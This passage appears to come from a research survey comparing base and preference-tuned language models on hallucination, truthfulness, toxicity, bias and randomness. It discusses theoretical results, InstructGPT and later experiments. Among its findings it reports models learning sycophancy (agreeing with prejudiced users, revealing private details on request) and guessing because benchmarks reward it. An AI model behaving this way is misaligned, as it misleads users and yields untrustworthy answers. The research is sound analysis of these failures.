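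Even a modest bias among raters can do damage. Under the usual assumption in reward modelling, people prefer an answer that scores 0.5 higher 62 per cent of the time. Here, a preference of that size for the error over the correct answer helps double the error's share. The penalty offers little protection because it measures only how far the model has moved from the base model. That distance, measured as KL divergence, is 0.27 with the raters who like flattery and 0.33 with the accurate ones, so the better result is penalised more.

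Cleaning can be written as a kind of preference tuning. Rewards of 0 for the correct answer, −0.8 for the error and 0 for "I do not know" produce exactly the last row of the table. Cleaning is limited because it rewards the correct answer and "I do not know" equally, so the correct answer remains two and a half times as likely as "I do not know". Accurate raters make it nearly seven times as likely. The figures for cleaning also assume that the model matches the frequencies in the cleaned text. A real model might learn to flatter from documents about other subjects and produce the error anyway.

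The value of β affects how varied the tuned model's responses are. When β is 0.1 instead of 0.5, a model tuned to the flattery-loving raters makes the error 99 per cent of the time, and one tuned to the accurate raters gives the correct answer more than 99 per cent of the time. Giving the same answer almost every time may suit a factual question but not a request for a poem. If the base model is equally likely to begin a poem in either of two ways, and raters score one of them 0.5 higher, that opening appears 73 per cent of the time when β is 0.5 and 99 per cent when β is 0.1. A filter that keeps both kinds of poem doesn't change the balance between them. A small β also raises the risk of over-optimising an imperfect reward model.

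### Why error-free text still leads to hallucination

A filter can remove false statements from the training text, but not those the model will invent later. Researchers call these inventions hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the source. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some base models will hallucinate even if every sentence in their training data is true.

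Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of their examples is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. The simplest version of the result makes these assumptions:

- The training documents are all true, contain at most one such fact each, and are independent samples from a source that doesn't change.
- There are far more false statements of this kind than true ones.
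- The training data give no clue as to which of the unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely to be.
- The model writes without a prompt.

The model must also be calibrated, which here has the unusual meaning that its probabilities for statements match how often those statements occur in the source. If the model gives every statement in a group the same probability, that probability must equal the group's average frequency.

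The argument relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of the facts in a large sample appear there exactly once, then about 20 per cent of the facts in further text from the same source will be new. A calibrated model has to write new statements at about that rate. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all its new statements are false. With at least 99 per cent probability,

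hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where M is the share of training facts seen exactly once, F is the number of facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods and n is the number of documents. Take a perfectly calibrated model with a million documents, a million falsehoods for every fact, and 20 per cent of facts seen once. It will hallucinate at least 19.3 per cent of the time. The bound can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated algorithm whose rate never exceeds M.

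The result doesn't cover hallucinations about facts that appear many times in the training data or that follow rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala note that even an obscure academic paper tends to be listed in several places, so their theory doesn't explain why models invent references, a well-known failing. They suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. They also acknowledge that real facts overlap and that documents usually contain several, which might lower the true minimum rate of hallucination.

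Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts may appear only once in training data, because public meeting notes and similar web posts contain plenty of unremarkable details and developers go to some effort to remove duplicates. Removing duplicates, a common form of data cleaning, may therefore increase the share of facts that a model sees only once.

### From lunches to errors in general

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, and the fourth is Vempala. The paper opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for one author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

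Their main idea is that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take it: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

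The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the model gets wrong, V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model will do badly on the test and so must also make errors when it generates text.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too little total probability, scaling those probabilities up would improve its log-probability on the training text, so a fully optimized model has no such gap. This argument doesn't depend on the network's design or on predicting one word at a time.

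For arbitrary facts with a single correct answer, the bound becomes

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with at least 99 per cent probability, where s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N is the number of examples, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once among a billion examples, a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong at least 19 per cent of the time. The 2023 formula would be useless here, because 300/364 is already more than 0.8.

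Cleaning can help with other errors. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause of error. Models copy misconceptions from their training data, and they say tuning after pretraining reduces some of these too. Models also make errors when they are poorly suited to a task, which better data would not necessarily fix. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably count the Ds in "DeepSeek", but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, spelled the word out and got it right.

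### Whether a model can avoid hallucinating

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would imitate ordinary text poorly and so would not be calibrated in their sense. Avoiding false answers therefore requires some loss of this kind of calibration, so the loss does not by itself show that later training has damaged the model.

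Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept most of the 2023 assumptions but replaced calibration with a simpler property, the probability that a model produces statements outside its training data. They proved that a model with this property will very probably hallucinate, and that adding training data cannot by itself prevent this. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either make invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. In these settings, variety and reliability conflict even before anyone collects preferences.

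As Das and Srivastava point out, a "fact" in these proofs is just a statement that the source of the text could have produced, so the proofs have no independent notion of truth. They also assume that a model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, which rules out correct inferences from what the model has read.

The theory predicts that a base model will still hallucinate even if every false document is removed from its training data, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on cleaning alone. But it doesn't show that preference tuning is necessary. A developer could also teach the model to decline questions by instruction tuning on examples that answer "I don't know", or could connect it to a database.

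### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach models to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point and never loses one. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model as the grader, but the benchmark's grading instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

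They propose adding a confidence target to existing tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 per cent confident. A wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is the target, so a target of 0.9 means a loss of 9 points. A model that is right with probability c then expects to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only when c is greater than t.

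The formula for preference tuning shows how such scores could change a model's behaviour if developers used them as rewards. Suppose a model is 40 per cent sure of an answer and β is 0.5. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering scores 0.4 on average and declining scores 0, so tuning multiplies the odds of answering by about 2.2. With a target of 0.9, answering scores −5 on average, and the odds of answering fall to almost nothing. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model to guess or to admit ignorance, depending on how its answers are scored.

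Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing raises test scores, but their argument that those scores shape training is less certain, because they didn't show how strongly the scores influence developers' choices. Some training does use right-or-wrong rewards directly. The last stage of Olmo 3's training, for example, rewarded math answers that passed an automatic check. Human raters, by contrast, can reward an honest "I don't know" if instructed to.

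OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, repeats that standard training and evaluation reward guessing. The summary of a talk by Vempala (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, makes the stronger claim that training after pretraining makes matters worse because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. This is too strong as a general statement about preference tuning, since Kalai and colleagues themselves cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

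### Disputes over the cause

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument about incentives and trace hallucination to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They argue that a transformer has to continue the text and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern of words is, not whether the model knows something, so they conclude that no reward can teach it when to decline. Their evidence comes from experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", a separate system that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and makes it abstain when a claim fails. They report that this prevented all false answers.

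Part of this objection does not apply to Kalai and colleagues' argument, which attributes the origin of hallucination to statistics and only its persistence to incentives. A transformer can also produce the words "I don't know" just as it can produce any others. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model could learn this as a pattern, but deny that the pattern could depend on what information the model has.

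There is evidence against that denial. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Reward-based training can use such a signal, although a model's internal confidence doesn't reach the user unless the model expresses it. The Licensing Oracle experiments suggest that outside checking works well where a reliable store of facts exists, but they don't show that other methods can't help.

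A different objection comes from the theory of computation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* recounts that Xu and colleagues (2024) defined hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a computable correct answer, and proved that no language model can avoid it on every input. This need not contradict the claim that only base models must hallucinate, because the definitions differ. Kalai and colleagues don't count "I don't know" as an error, but under the stricter definition it would seem to be a mismatch whenever a correct answer exists.

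*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that tests and reward models add to it by scoring confident answers higher. It raises the same concern about language models that grade other models, because they tend to give long answers higher scores and often mark fluent errors as correct. Replacing human raters with AI raters may therefore not remove the incentive to bluff.

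How much each cause contributes is still unclear. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't separate them by experiment. Its design compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally able to find the fact in both cases, but the honest reply is different, so a difference in its behaviour would be hard to explain by missing knowledge alone.

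## Experiments on truthfulness, toxicity and social bias before and after preference tuning

Researchers have tested whether preference tuning makes models more truthful by giving base models the same tests before and after tuning. The experiments in this section cover base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models. None used an uncensored model or tested data cleaning as a replacement for tuning.

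### InstructGPT

The best-known early comparison is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI. They applied RLHF to GPT-3, a base model, at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' answers, four to nine at a time. Most of the requests came from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website. Instruction tuning used about 13,000 requests, the rankings covered 33,000, and the final reinforcement learning used 31,000. Each model size had four versions, which were a base model, an instruction-tuned model, an RLHF model, and a second RLHF model that also continued training on ordinary pretraining text. The name InstructGPT usually refers to the last version.

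Raters preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model to answers from the largest GPT-3 model, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT's answer 85 per cent of the time. A second group of raters, who had not produced any of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

These results show that the tuning gave raters more of what they wanted, as intended, but not that the answers were true. To test truthfulness, Ouyang and colleagues looked at tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the text supplied. Made-up information appeared in 41 per cent of GPT-3's answers and 21 per cent of InstructGPT's.

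They also used TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, whose 817 questions include one about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model can avoid falsehood by saying nothing useful, so the stricter score counts only answers that are both true and informative. The table gives automatic scores for the largest models. Each model first saw six sample questions with answers for the TruthfulQA row, but no examples for the last four rows.

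| Test | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Toxicity, no instruction about tone (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, asked to be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Winogender, bias (higher is better) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
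| CrowS-Pairs, bias (higher is better) | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, everyday common sense (%) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| Translation from French | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Instruction tuning alone hardly changed the TruthfulQA score. The instruction-tuned model gave true answers 51.5 per cent of the time, but about half of those were uninformative. Most of the gain came with RLHF, which is evidence that comparisons add something beyond good examples. However, the automatic scores may overstate the benefit of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but they described the gain in human ratings as small, though significant. The smallest InstructGPT was slightly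 less truthful than the GPT-3 of the same size.

The tuned models still accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories and attributed them to unnamed experts. It also sometimes hedged needlessly, saying for example that there was no way to predict accurately what a cannonball fired at a pumpkin would do. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused the hedging by telling raters to reward humility about uncertain matters.

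### Toxicity, bias and the alignment tax in InstructGPT

The team measured toxicity by having the models continue partial passages and scoring the results with Perspective API, an automatic detector of abusive language. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but was no less toxic without that instruction. When the prompt asked for biased language, InstructGPT was far more toxic than GPT-3.

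RLHF had therefore made the model better at following instructions about tone, whether the tone was good or bad. This matches the training, in which Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first. The researchers did not settle when a model should refuse, leaving that to later work. Human raters judged the instruction-tuned model the least toxic, but it continued the passages least naturally, possibly because it wrote very short or broken replies.

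Ouyang and colleagues measured social bias with Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which contain pairs of sentences that can reveal a stereotype. A model scores 1 if it finds both sentences equally likely and 0 if it is certain of one of them. InstructGPT scored almost the same as GPT-3 on both tests, and its scores fell when it was asked to be respectful. But a low score means only that a model strongly favours one sentence in a pair, which may not be the stereotyped one. The team thought the respectful prompt might simply have made the models more certain.

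The last four rows of the table show the alignment tax. RLHF without pretraining text lowered the score on each of these tests. Mixing further training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered most of the losses in reading and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but it did little for DROP. Most of the loss on DROP had come with instruction tuning, so a developer who skipped only the preference comparisons would still have seen it.

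A simpler remedy would be to increase β, the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on their smallest model, raising the penalty to 100 times its usual value. The lost abilities didn't fully return, and the reward fell sharply. Continuing to train the model on its old task worked better than raising the penalty.

### "More RLHF, More Trust?"

InstructGPT's raters had detailed instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases. Many developers instead use public, general-purpose preference data. Li and colleagues tested how training on such data affects four base models: Llama-7B and Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

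Li and colleagues used about 100,000 human choices between two replies from an AI assistant, taken from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness collection. They first tuned each model to imitate the chosen replies, then made one version of the result with PPO and another with DPO. The reward model matched human choices on 69 per cent of the pairs not used to train it. They tested the models before tuning, after imitation and after preference tuning.

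| Quality | What the test measured | Overall change | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of a sentence | Negligible | A slight rise after imitation, then a fall |
| Stereotypes | How many of 1,152 prejudiced statements the model agreed with | From under 40 per cent to over 80 per cent | Mostly after imitation |
| Ethics | How many of 983 wrong actions the model failed to call wrong | From 56.8 per cent to 38.3 (PPO) or 40.3 (DPO) | After both steps |
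| Truthfulness | Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions | Down by a quarter on average | Mostly after imitation |
| Privacy | How often the model revealed details the user had asked it to keep private | Leaks up by 12 per cent | Mostly after preference tuning |

Three of the five qualities got worse, so critics of RLHF can fairly cite these results. But two of the three declined mainly during instruction tuning, when the models were imitating good replies and had not yet been trained on comparisons. Dropping preference tuning and keeping instruction tuning on the same replies would have avoided only the increase in privacy leaks. Instruction tuning also reflected human preferences, because people had picked the replies that the models copied.

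The two training steps had opposite effects on toxicity, which roughly cancelled out in these experiments. Perspective API rated 5.7 per cent of the chosen replies as highly toxic, compared with 8.6 per cent of the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen replies teaches the model to reproduce their toxic text along with the rest, while comparing chosen and rejected replies moves it away from the one that is usually more toxic.

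### Why one set of preferences can help and harm

Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data taught the models sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. In the stereotype test, the user states a prejudice and asks whether the model agrees, so a sycophantic model says yes. Something similar could explain the privacy results. The user gives the model private information and says it must stay private, then asks for it. A model that has learned to satisfy the latest request will reveal it.

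The same habit of answering "yes" could also explain some of the improvement on the ethics test, which asks the model whether an action is against human morality. Every action in the test is wrong, so "yes" is always the right answer. A model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would look more prejudiced on one test and more ethical on the other, without any change in its grasp of either subject. The ethics test would need to include harmless actions to rule this out.

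Li and colleagues also tried to trace the changes to particular training examples. They estimated how a model's behaviour would shift if each example counted for slightly more, without retraining the model each time. When they picked out examples that seemed likely to do harm, the estimates mostly matched their intuition. They propose removing such examples from preference data, which would apply data cleaning to the later stage of training, but the estimates alone don't prove that this would work.

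InstructGPT became more truthful on TruthfulQA, while Li and colleagues' models became less so. Several differences might explain this. OpenAI told its contractors to consider whether an answer was true, whereas Li and colleagues used a public dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their largest model was also much smaller than the largest InstructGPT, and the smallest InstructGPT did not improve either. Finally, their test had models pick from a list of answers instead of writing their own, as InstructGPT did.

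### Preference tuning aimed at factual accuracy

If general preferences don't reliably reward truth, developers can train models for factuality instead. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this with DPO and no human raters in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. Human fact-checking is expensive. Earlier researchers had spent about $2,000 checking 505 short biographies, which took about nine minutes each.

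Their method has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to a request, such as one for a short biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma.
2. GPT-3.5 breaks each answer into separate claims, for example that Ma was born in Paris.
3. A program scores the claims. In one version, a small model checks each claim against Wikipedia. In the other, GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, a language model answers it 20 times, and the score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one.
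4. For each pair of answers, the one with the higher average score becomes the preferred answer, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The second version needs no reference text, because it uses the model's confidence as a rough guide to accuracy.

Tian and colleagues trained models on biographies of 296 people and questions about 150 medical conditions, then tested them on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The table compares versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The first row is Meta's chat model, which Meta tuned with ordinary RLHF. The second is the base model trained to imitate sampled answers to the same kinds of question.

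| Version of Llama 2 | Biographies: correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Medical answers: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 19.0 | 6.4 | 75% | 64% |
| Instruction tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% | 64% |
| DPO, claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% | 78% |
| DPO, claims scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% | 70% |

Ordinary RLHF produced longer biographies, with more correct claims and more wrong ones. Tuning for accuracy with Wikipedia cut the number of wrong claims by more than half compared with instruction tuning and raised the number of correct ones. The confidence method worked mostly by leaving claims out.

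To check that the models hadn't merely learned to exploit the automatic score, Tian and colleagues paid people to compare biographies written by models built on the first Llama with the relevant Wikipedia articles. By their count, accuracy rose from 58 per cent after instruction tuning to 85 per cent after the DPO stage. The style suffered, however, as the DPO models wrote plainer sentences and put events out of order in some biographies.

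The accuracy training also worked on top of ordinary RLHF, raising the share of correct claims in the chat model's biographies from 75 to 83 per cent. A developer can make a model both helpful and accurate, although these tests covered only two narrow tasks and models of one size.

### When better answers make a worse model

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, looked for the steps in tuning that cause hallucination. They first had the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 write biographies. When the model could look things up in Wikipedia, the share of its claims that were correct rose from 39 to 55 per cent. The biographies it wrote this way seemed ideal for training.

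Instruction tuning on the looked-up biographies made the model less accurate: 35.7 per cent of its claims were correct, compared with 37.9 per cent after tuning on biographies it had written unaided. DPO with the looked-up biographies as preferred answers and the unaided ones as rejected answers lowered accuracy further, to 23.5 per cent, and the average number of wrong claims rose to 35, from 22 in the base model. When both answers in each pair came from the model itself and an automatic fact-checker chose between them, accuracy rose to 41.6 per cent.

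Lin and colleagues explain that the looked-up biographies contained facts the model had never learned. Training on them taught it to write as if it knew such facts, so it invented them. This matters for the proposal to replace preferences with carefully chosen text because, at least at the tuning stage, a true and well-written example can encourage false statements if it goes beyond what the model knows.

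The team then tried to fix the whole tuning process for a 70-billion-parameter model. Ordinary tuning meant instruction tuning on 3,200 human-written answers, followed by DPO with the model itself as the judge. The revised process, FLAME, first sorts requests into those that need facts, such as a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig on the moon. For factual requests, it trains the model on the model's own earlier answers instead of human ones. DPO then uses extra pairs of answers in which a program with access to reference texts has picked the more accurate one.

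FLAME raised the accuracy of biographies by 5.6 percentage points over ordinary tuning. In a separate test of instruction following, it beat the ordinary version 51.2 per cent of the time, so helpfulness did not measurably fall. Lin and colleagues attribute part of the original inaccuracy to reward models that favour long, detailed answers, which leave more room for error.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) notes that raters often prefer fluent or confident answers even when they are incorrect. Its method, F-DPO, marks each answer as factual or not, swaps the preference labels where raters chose a false answer over a true one, and gives extra weight to pairs whose answers differ in correctness. The paper accepts the critics' complaint about raters but treats it as a reason to correct the preference data.

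### Open and hidden prejudice

A model that denies a stereotype when asked about it may still use the stereotype elsewhere. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between people's stated attitudes and their automatic associations. Valentin Hofmann and others (*Nature*, 2024) applied this distinction to language models in a study of dialect prejudice, as did Xuechunzi Bai and others (*PNAS*, 2025) in a study of models that pass explicit tests of bias. Hofmann and Bai later worked together on *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which cites both studies as evidence that bias can persist in indirect tests after alignment has removed it from direct ones.

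Sun and colleagues tested whether tuning leaves the hidden bias in place or makes it worse. They compared the base and tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 9,232 prompts. In an explicit prompt, they asked the model how far it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", while in an implicit prompt they gave it the same words to match up. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or for good and bad qualities.

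Tuning reduced bias on the explicit prompts, from 49.6 per cent of answers to 8.1 per cent, but increased it on the implicit prompts. On those, the base model linked "black" with the negative word 64.1 per cent of the time and the tuned model 91.4 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random matching.

This is probably because the tuned model doesn't treat the ambiguous prompts as being about race. To test this on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter versions, Sun and colleagues took the model's internal numbers for "black" and "white" in the matching task and inserted them into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. This pushed the tuned model's answer towards colour, while the base model favoured neither answer by much. Training against racism will have no effect here if it depends on the model recognising that race is involved.

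Two further tests support this explanation. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model made the biased match only 38.5 per cent of the time, which is below chance. Altering the smaller tuned model so that it processed "black" and "white" as racial terms reduced its rate of biased matches from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

The result with names also makes it less clear how much racial prejudice the implicit test measures. A revolver may be black in colour, and English uses "black" in many negative phrases that have no racial origin. If the tuned model interprets the words as colours, some of its matches may reflect those uses. A model that sorts job applications will process names more often than colour words, and the tuned model did well on names. The study shows that a good score on explicit questions can't establish that a model is free of bias,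 but it doesn't show that tuning makes models treat people more unfairly. It also compares Meta's finished model with the base version, so it can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of the instruction tuning before it.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found a similar pattern across released models from different companies. Models with more safety training avoided stereotypes in tasks that looked like tests of bias, but not in others. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, gave the least stereotyped answers in the study on one question-answering task. Two versions of Grok 4.1, which the study treats as less aligned, gave stereotyped answers at a high rate on every task and seldom refused. This comparison is weaker evidence than one between two versions of the same model, because the companies' models differ in much more than their safety training and Grok is itself a tuned model.

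### Recent comparisons of factual accuracy

Later comparisons of base models with their tuned versions give conflicting results on accuracy, partly because they test different things. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared pairs on TruthfulQA and on FaithDial, a set of conversations in which replies should stick to a source. The tuned versions hallucinated less on the two measures the paper rates as more reliable, one of which used GPT-4 as the judge. Two cruder measures showed no significant improvement on FaithDial.

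*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In every family with an available base model, the tuned version did as well or better overall, though tuning lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models on some tasks. The comparison excluded Microsoft's Phi-4 because the company, citing safety concerns, had not released its base model. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), base models did better than tuned ones in most categories of a medical test that included diagnosis and dosage.

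The strongest recent evidence for base models comes from Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*. They entered a competition in which a model must recall facts, such as the area of a lake, the capacity of a stadium, or the city where someone died. Some questions have no answer, because the person is alive or the company isn't listed on a stock exchange. On those questions, a model gets full marks for giving no answer and no marks for guessing.

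The best system built on the base version of Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 68.4 per cent, while the best one built on the tuned version, used through its chat interface, scored 56.8 per cent. The base model did better on all six kinds of question.

Part of this gap came from differences in the prompts. When Khalil and Mourad ran the winning system on both versions with the same prompts and everything else equal, it shrank from 11.6 to 8.5 points. In the same comparison on three other pairs, a smaller Gemma 3 also lost 8.5 points after tuning, but Mistral-Nemo lost 1.6 and the older Gemma 2 lost nothing.

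Khalil and Mourad also checked whether the tuned models could still produce the right answer. On 100 questions about area, the base version of the larger Gemma 3 gave the right figure at least once in several attempts for 95 questions, and the tuned version for 69. For Gemma 2, the numbers were 82 and 77. They conclude that some tuning makes models forget facts, though an answer that didn't appear in several attempts may only have become rare. The loss depends on how a company tunes its model, so it isn't inevitable. Like Sun and colleagues, they tested finished products, so their results can't show which stage of tuning was responsible.

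### The problem of testing base models fairly

The prompt affects all these comparisons, especially those involving base models. A base model treats a question as text to continue, so it may fail to give an answer that it would give if the prompt were formatted differently.

Khalil and Mourad gave their base model unfinished sentences to complete instead of questions. To get a lake's area, for example, they first wrote several sentences stating the areas of other lakes. The examples came from training data with known answers, and the team chose them to cover both small and large numbers. For most kinds of question, about a third of the examples showed that "none" was an acceptable answer. The system then sampled between 64 and 256 completions for each question and kept only the answers that recurred. For a city of death, at least 40 per cent of the completions had to agree. The system also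 prompted the model 16 times to check whether the person was alive, because the model sometimes consistently named a place of death for someone who hadn't died.

So the system withheld answers largely because of the examples and the counting around the model. Someone who typed a single question into the same base model would not get this protection. The experiment is good evidence about what the base model had learned, but not about how it would serve an ordinary user.

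OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-3. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix to add to requests so that GPT-3 would behave more like an assistant, and the team used the one the reward model scored highest. GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time with this prefix and 85 per cent without it. InstructGPT also won on requests that customers had written for GPT-3.

On TruthfulQA, the prompt had a larger effect. With six sample questions and answers, 28 per cent of GPT-3's answers were true. With an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, 57 per cent were true. But the share that was both true and informative fell slightly, from 25 to 23 per cent, so the instruction had mainly made GPT-3 avoid answering. A researcher who reported only the share of true answers could halve or double the apparent benefit of tuning by choosing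 the prompt. The choice doesn't change the conclusion here, because the largest InstructGPT's worst result across the three prompts Ouyang and colleagues tried was better than GPT-3's best on both measures.

Other results are less certain. Li and colleagues gave their base models no examples and counted only the answer "yes" as a sign of prejudice. A base model that went off topic would have counted as unprejudiced, so some of the apparent increase in bias could come from tuned models learning to answer the question. The prompts ended partway through a reply, where the model had to choose between yes and no, which reduced this risk but couldn't remove it. In Sun and colleagues' study, the base model's 49.6 per cent on explicit questions is close to what a model might score by answering at random. It may show real prejudice, or only that the model couldn't use the rating scale properly.

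*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* reports that models hallucinate less when they choose the most probable words than when they sample more freely. If an experiment uses different sampling settings before and after tuning, a difference in the results may therefore come from the settings rather than the tuning.

The fair prompt depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out whether tuning destroys knowledge, researchers should give each version the prompt that suits it best, and also try the same prompt on both, as Khalil and Mourad did. To decide which model to offer the public, they should ask ordinary questions and judge the first answer. A base model that needs examples, repeated sampling and a separate check for each kind of question could still be useful to a company building a database, because the company can do that work once and reuse it.

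## Experiments on variety, creativity and calibration before and after preference tuning

The case for base models is strongest in tasks with no single right answer. Someone who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, and someone who asks for a random number wants every number to be equally likely, whereas a quiz question needs only the answer most likely to be correct. Most of the experiments in this section compare a base model with tuned versions of it. None of them tests uncensored models or data cleaning.

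### Random numbers and games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The other three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, a published recipe from the Allen Institute for AI: instruction tuning (Tulu-SFT), then DPO (Tulu-DPO), then reinforcement learning (Tulu-Full).

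The researchers first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The tuned models heavily favoured 7, as people do. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. On a standard measure of distance from equal counts, the tuned models scored roughly ten or more times worse than the base models.

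Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, did not fix this in the smaller tuned models. Even when West and Potts raised it until the models' next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, the numbers were still less even, apparently because much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, they all used the numbers more evenly, and the three larger Tulu models were more even than the base model, but they achieved this by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence of this kind most often has three repeats, as did the sequences from the base models. The tuned models most often produced no repeats, which happens in only about one in 650 random sequences.

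West and Potts then had the models play rock, paper, scissors and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places. The opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| Player | Rock, paper, scissors (8B) | Rock, paper, scissors (70B) | Hide and seek (8B) | Hide and seek (70B) |
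|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
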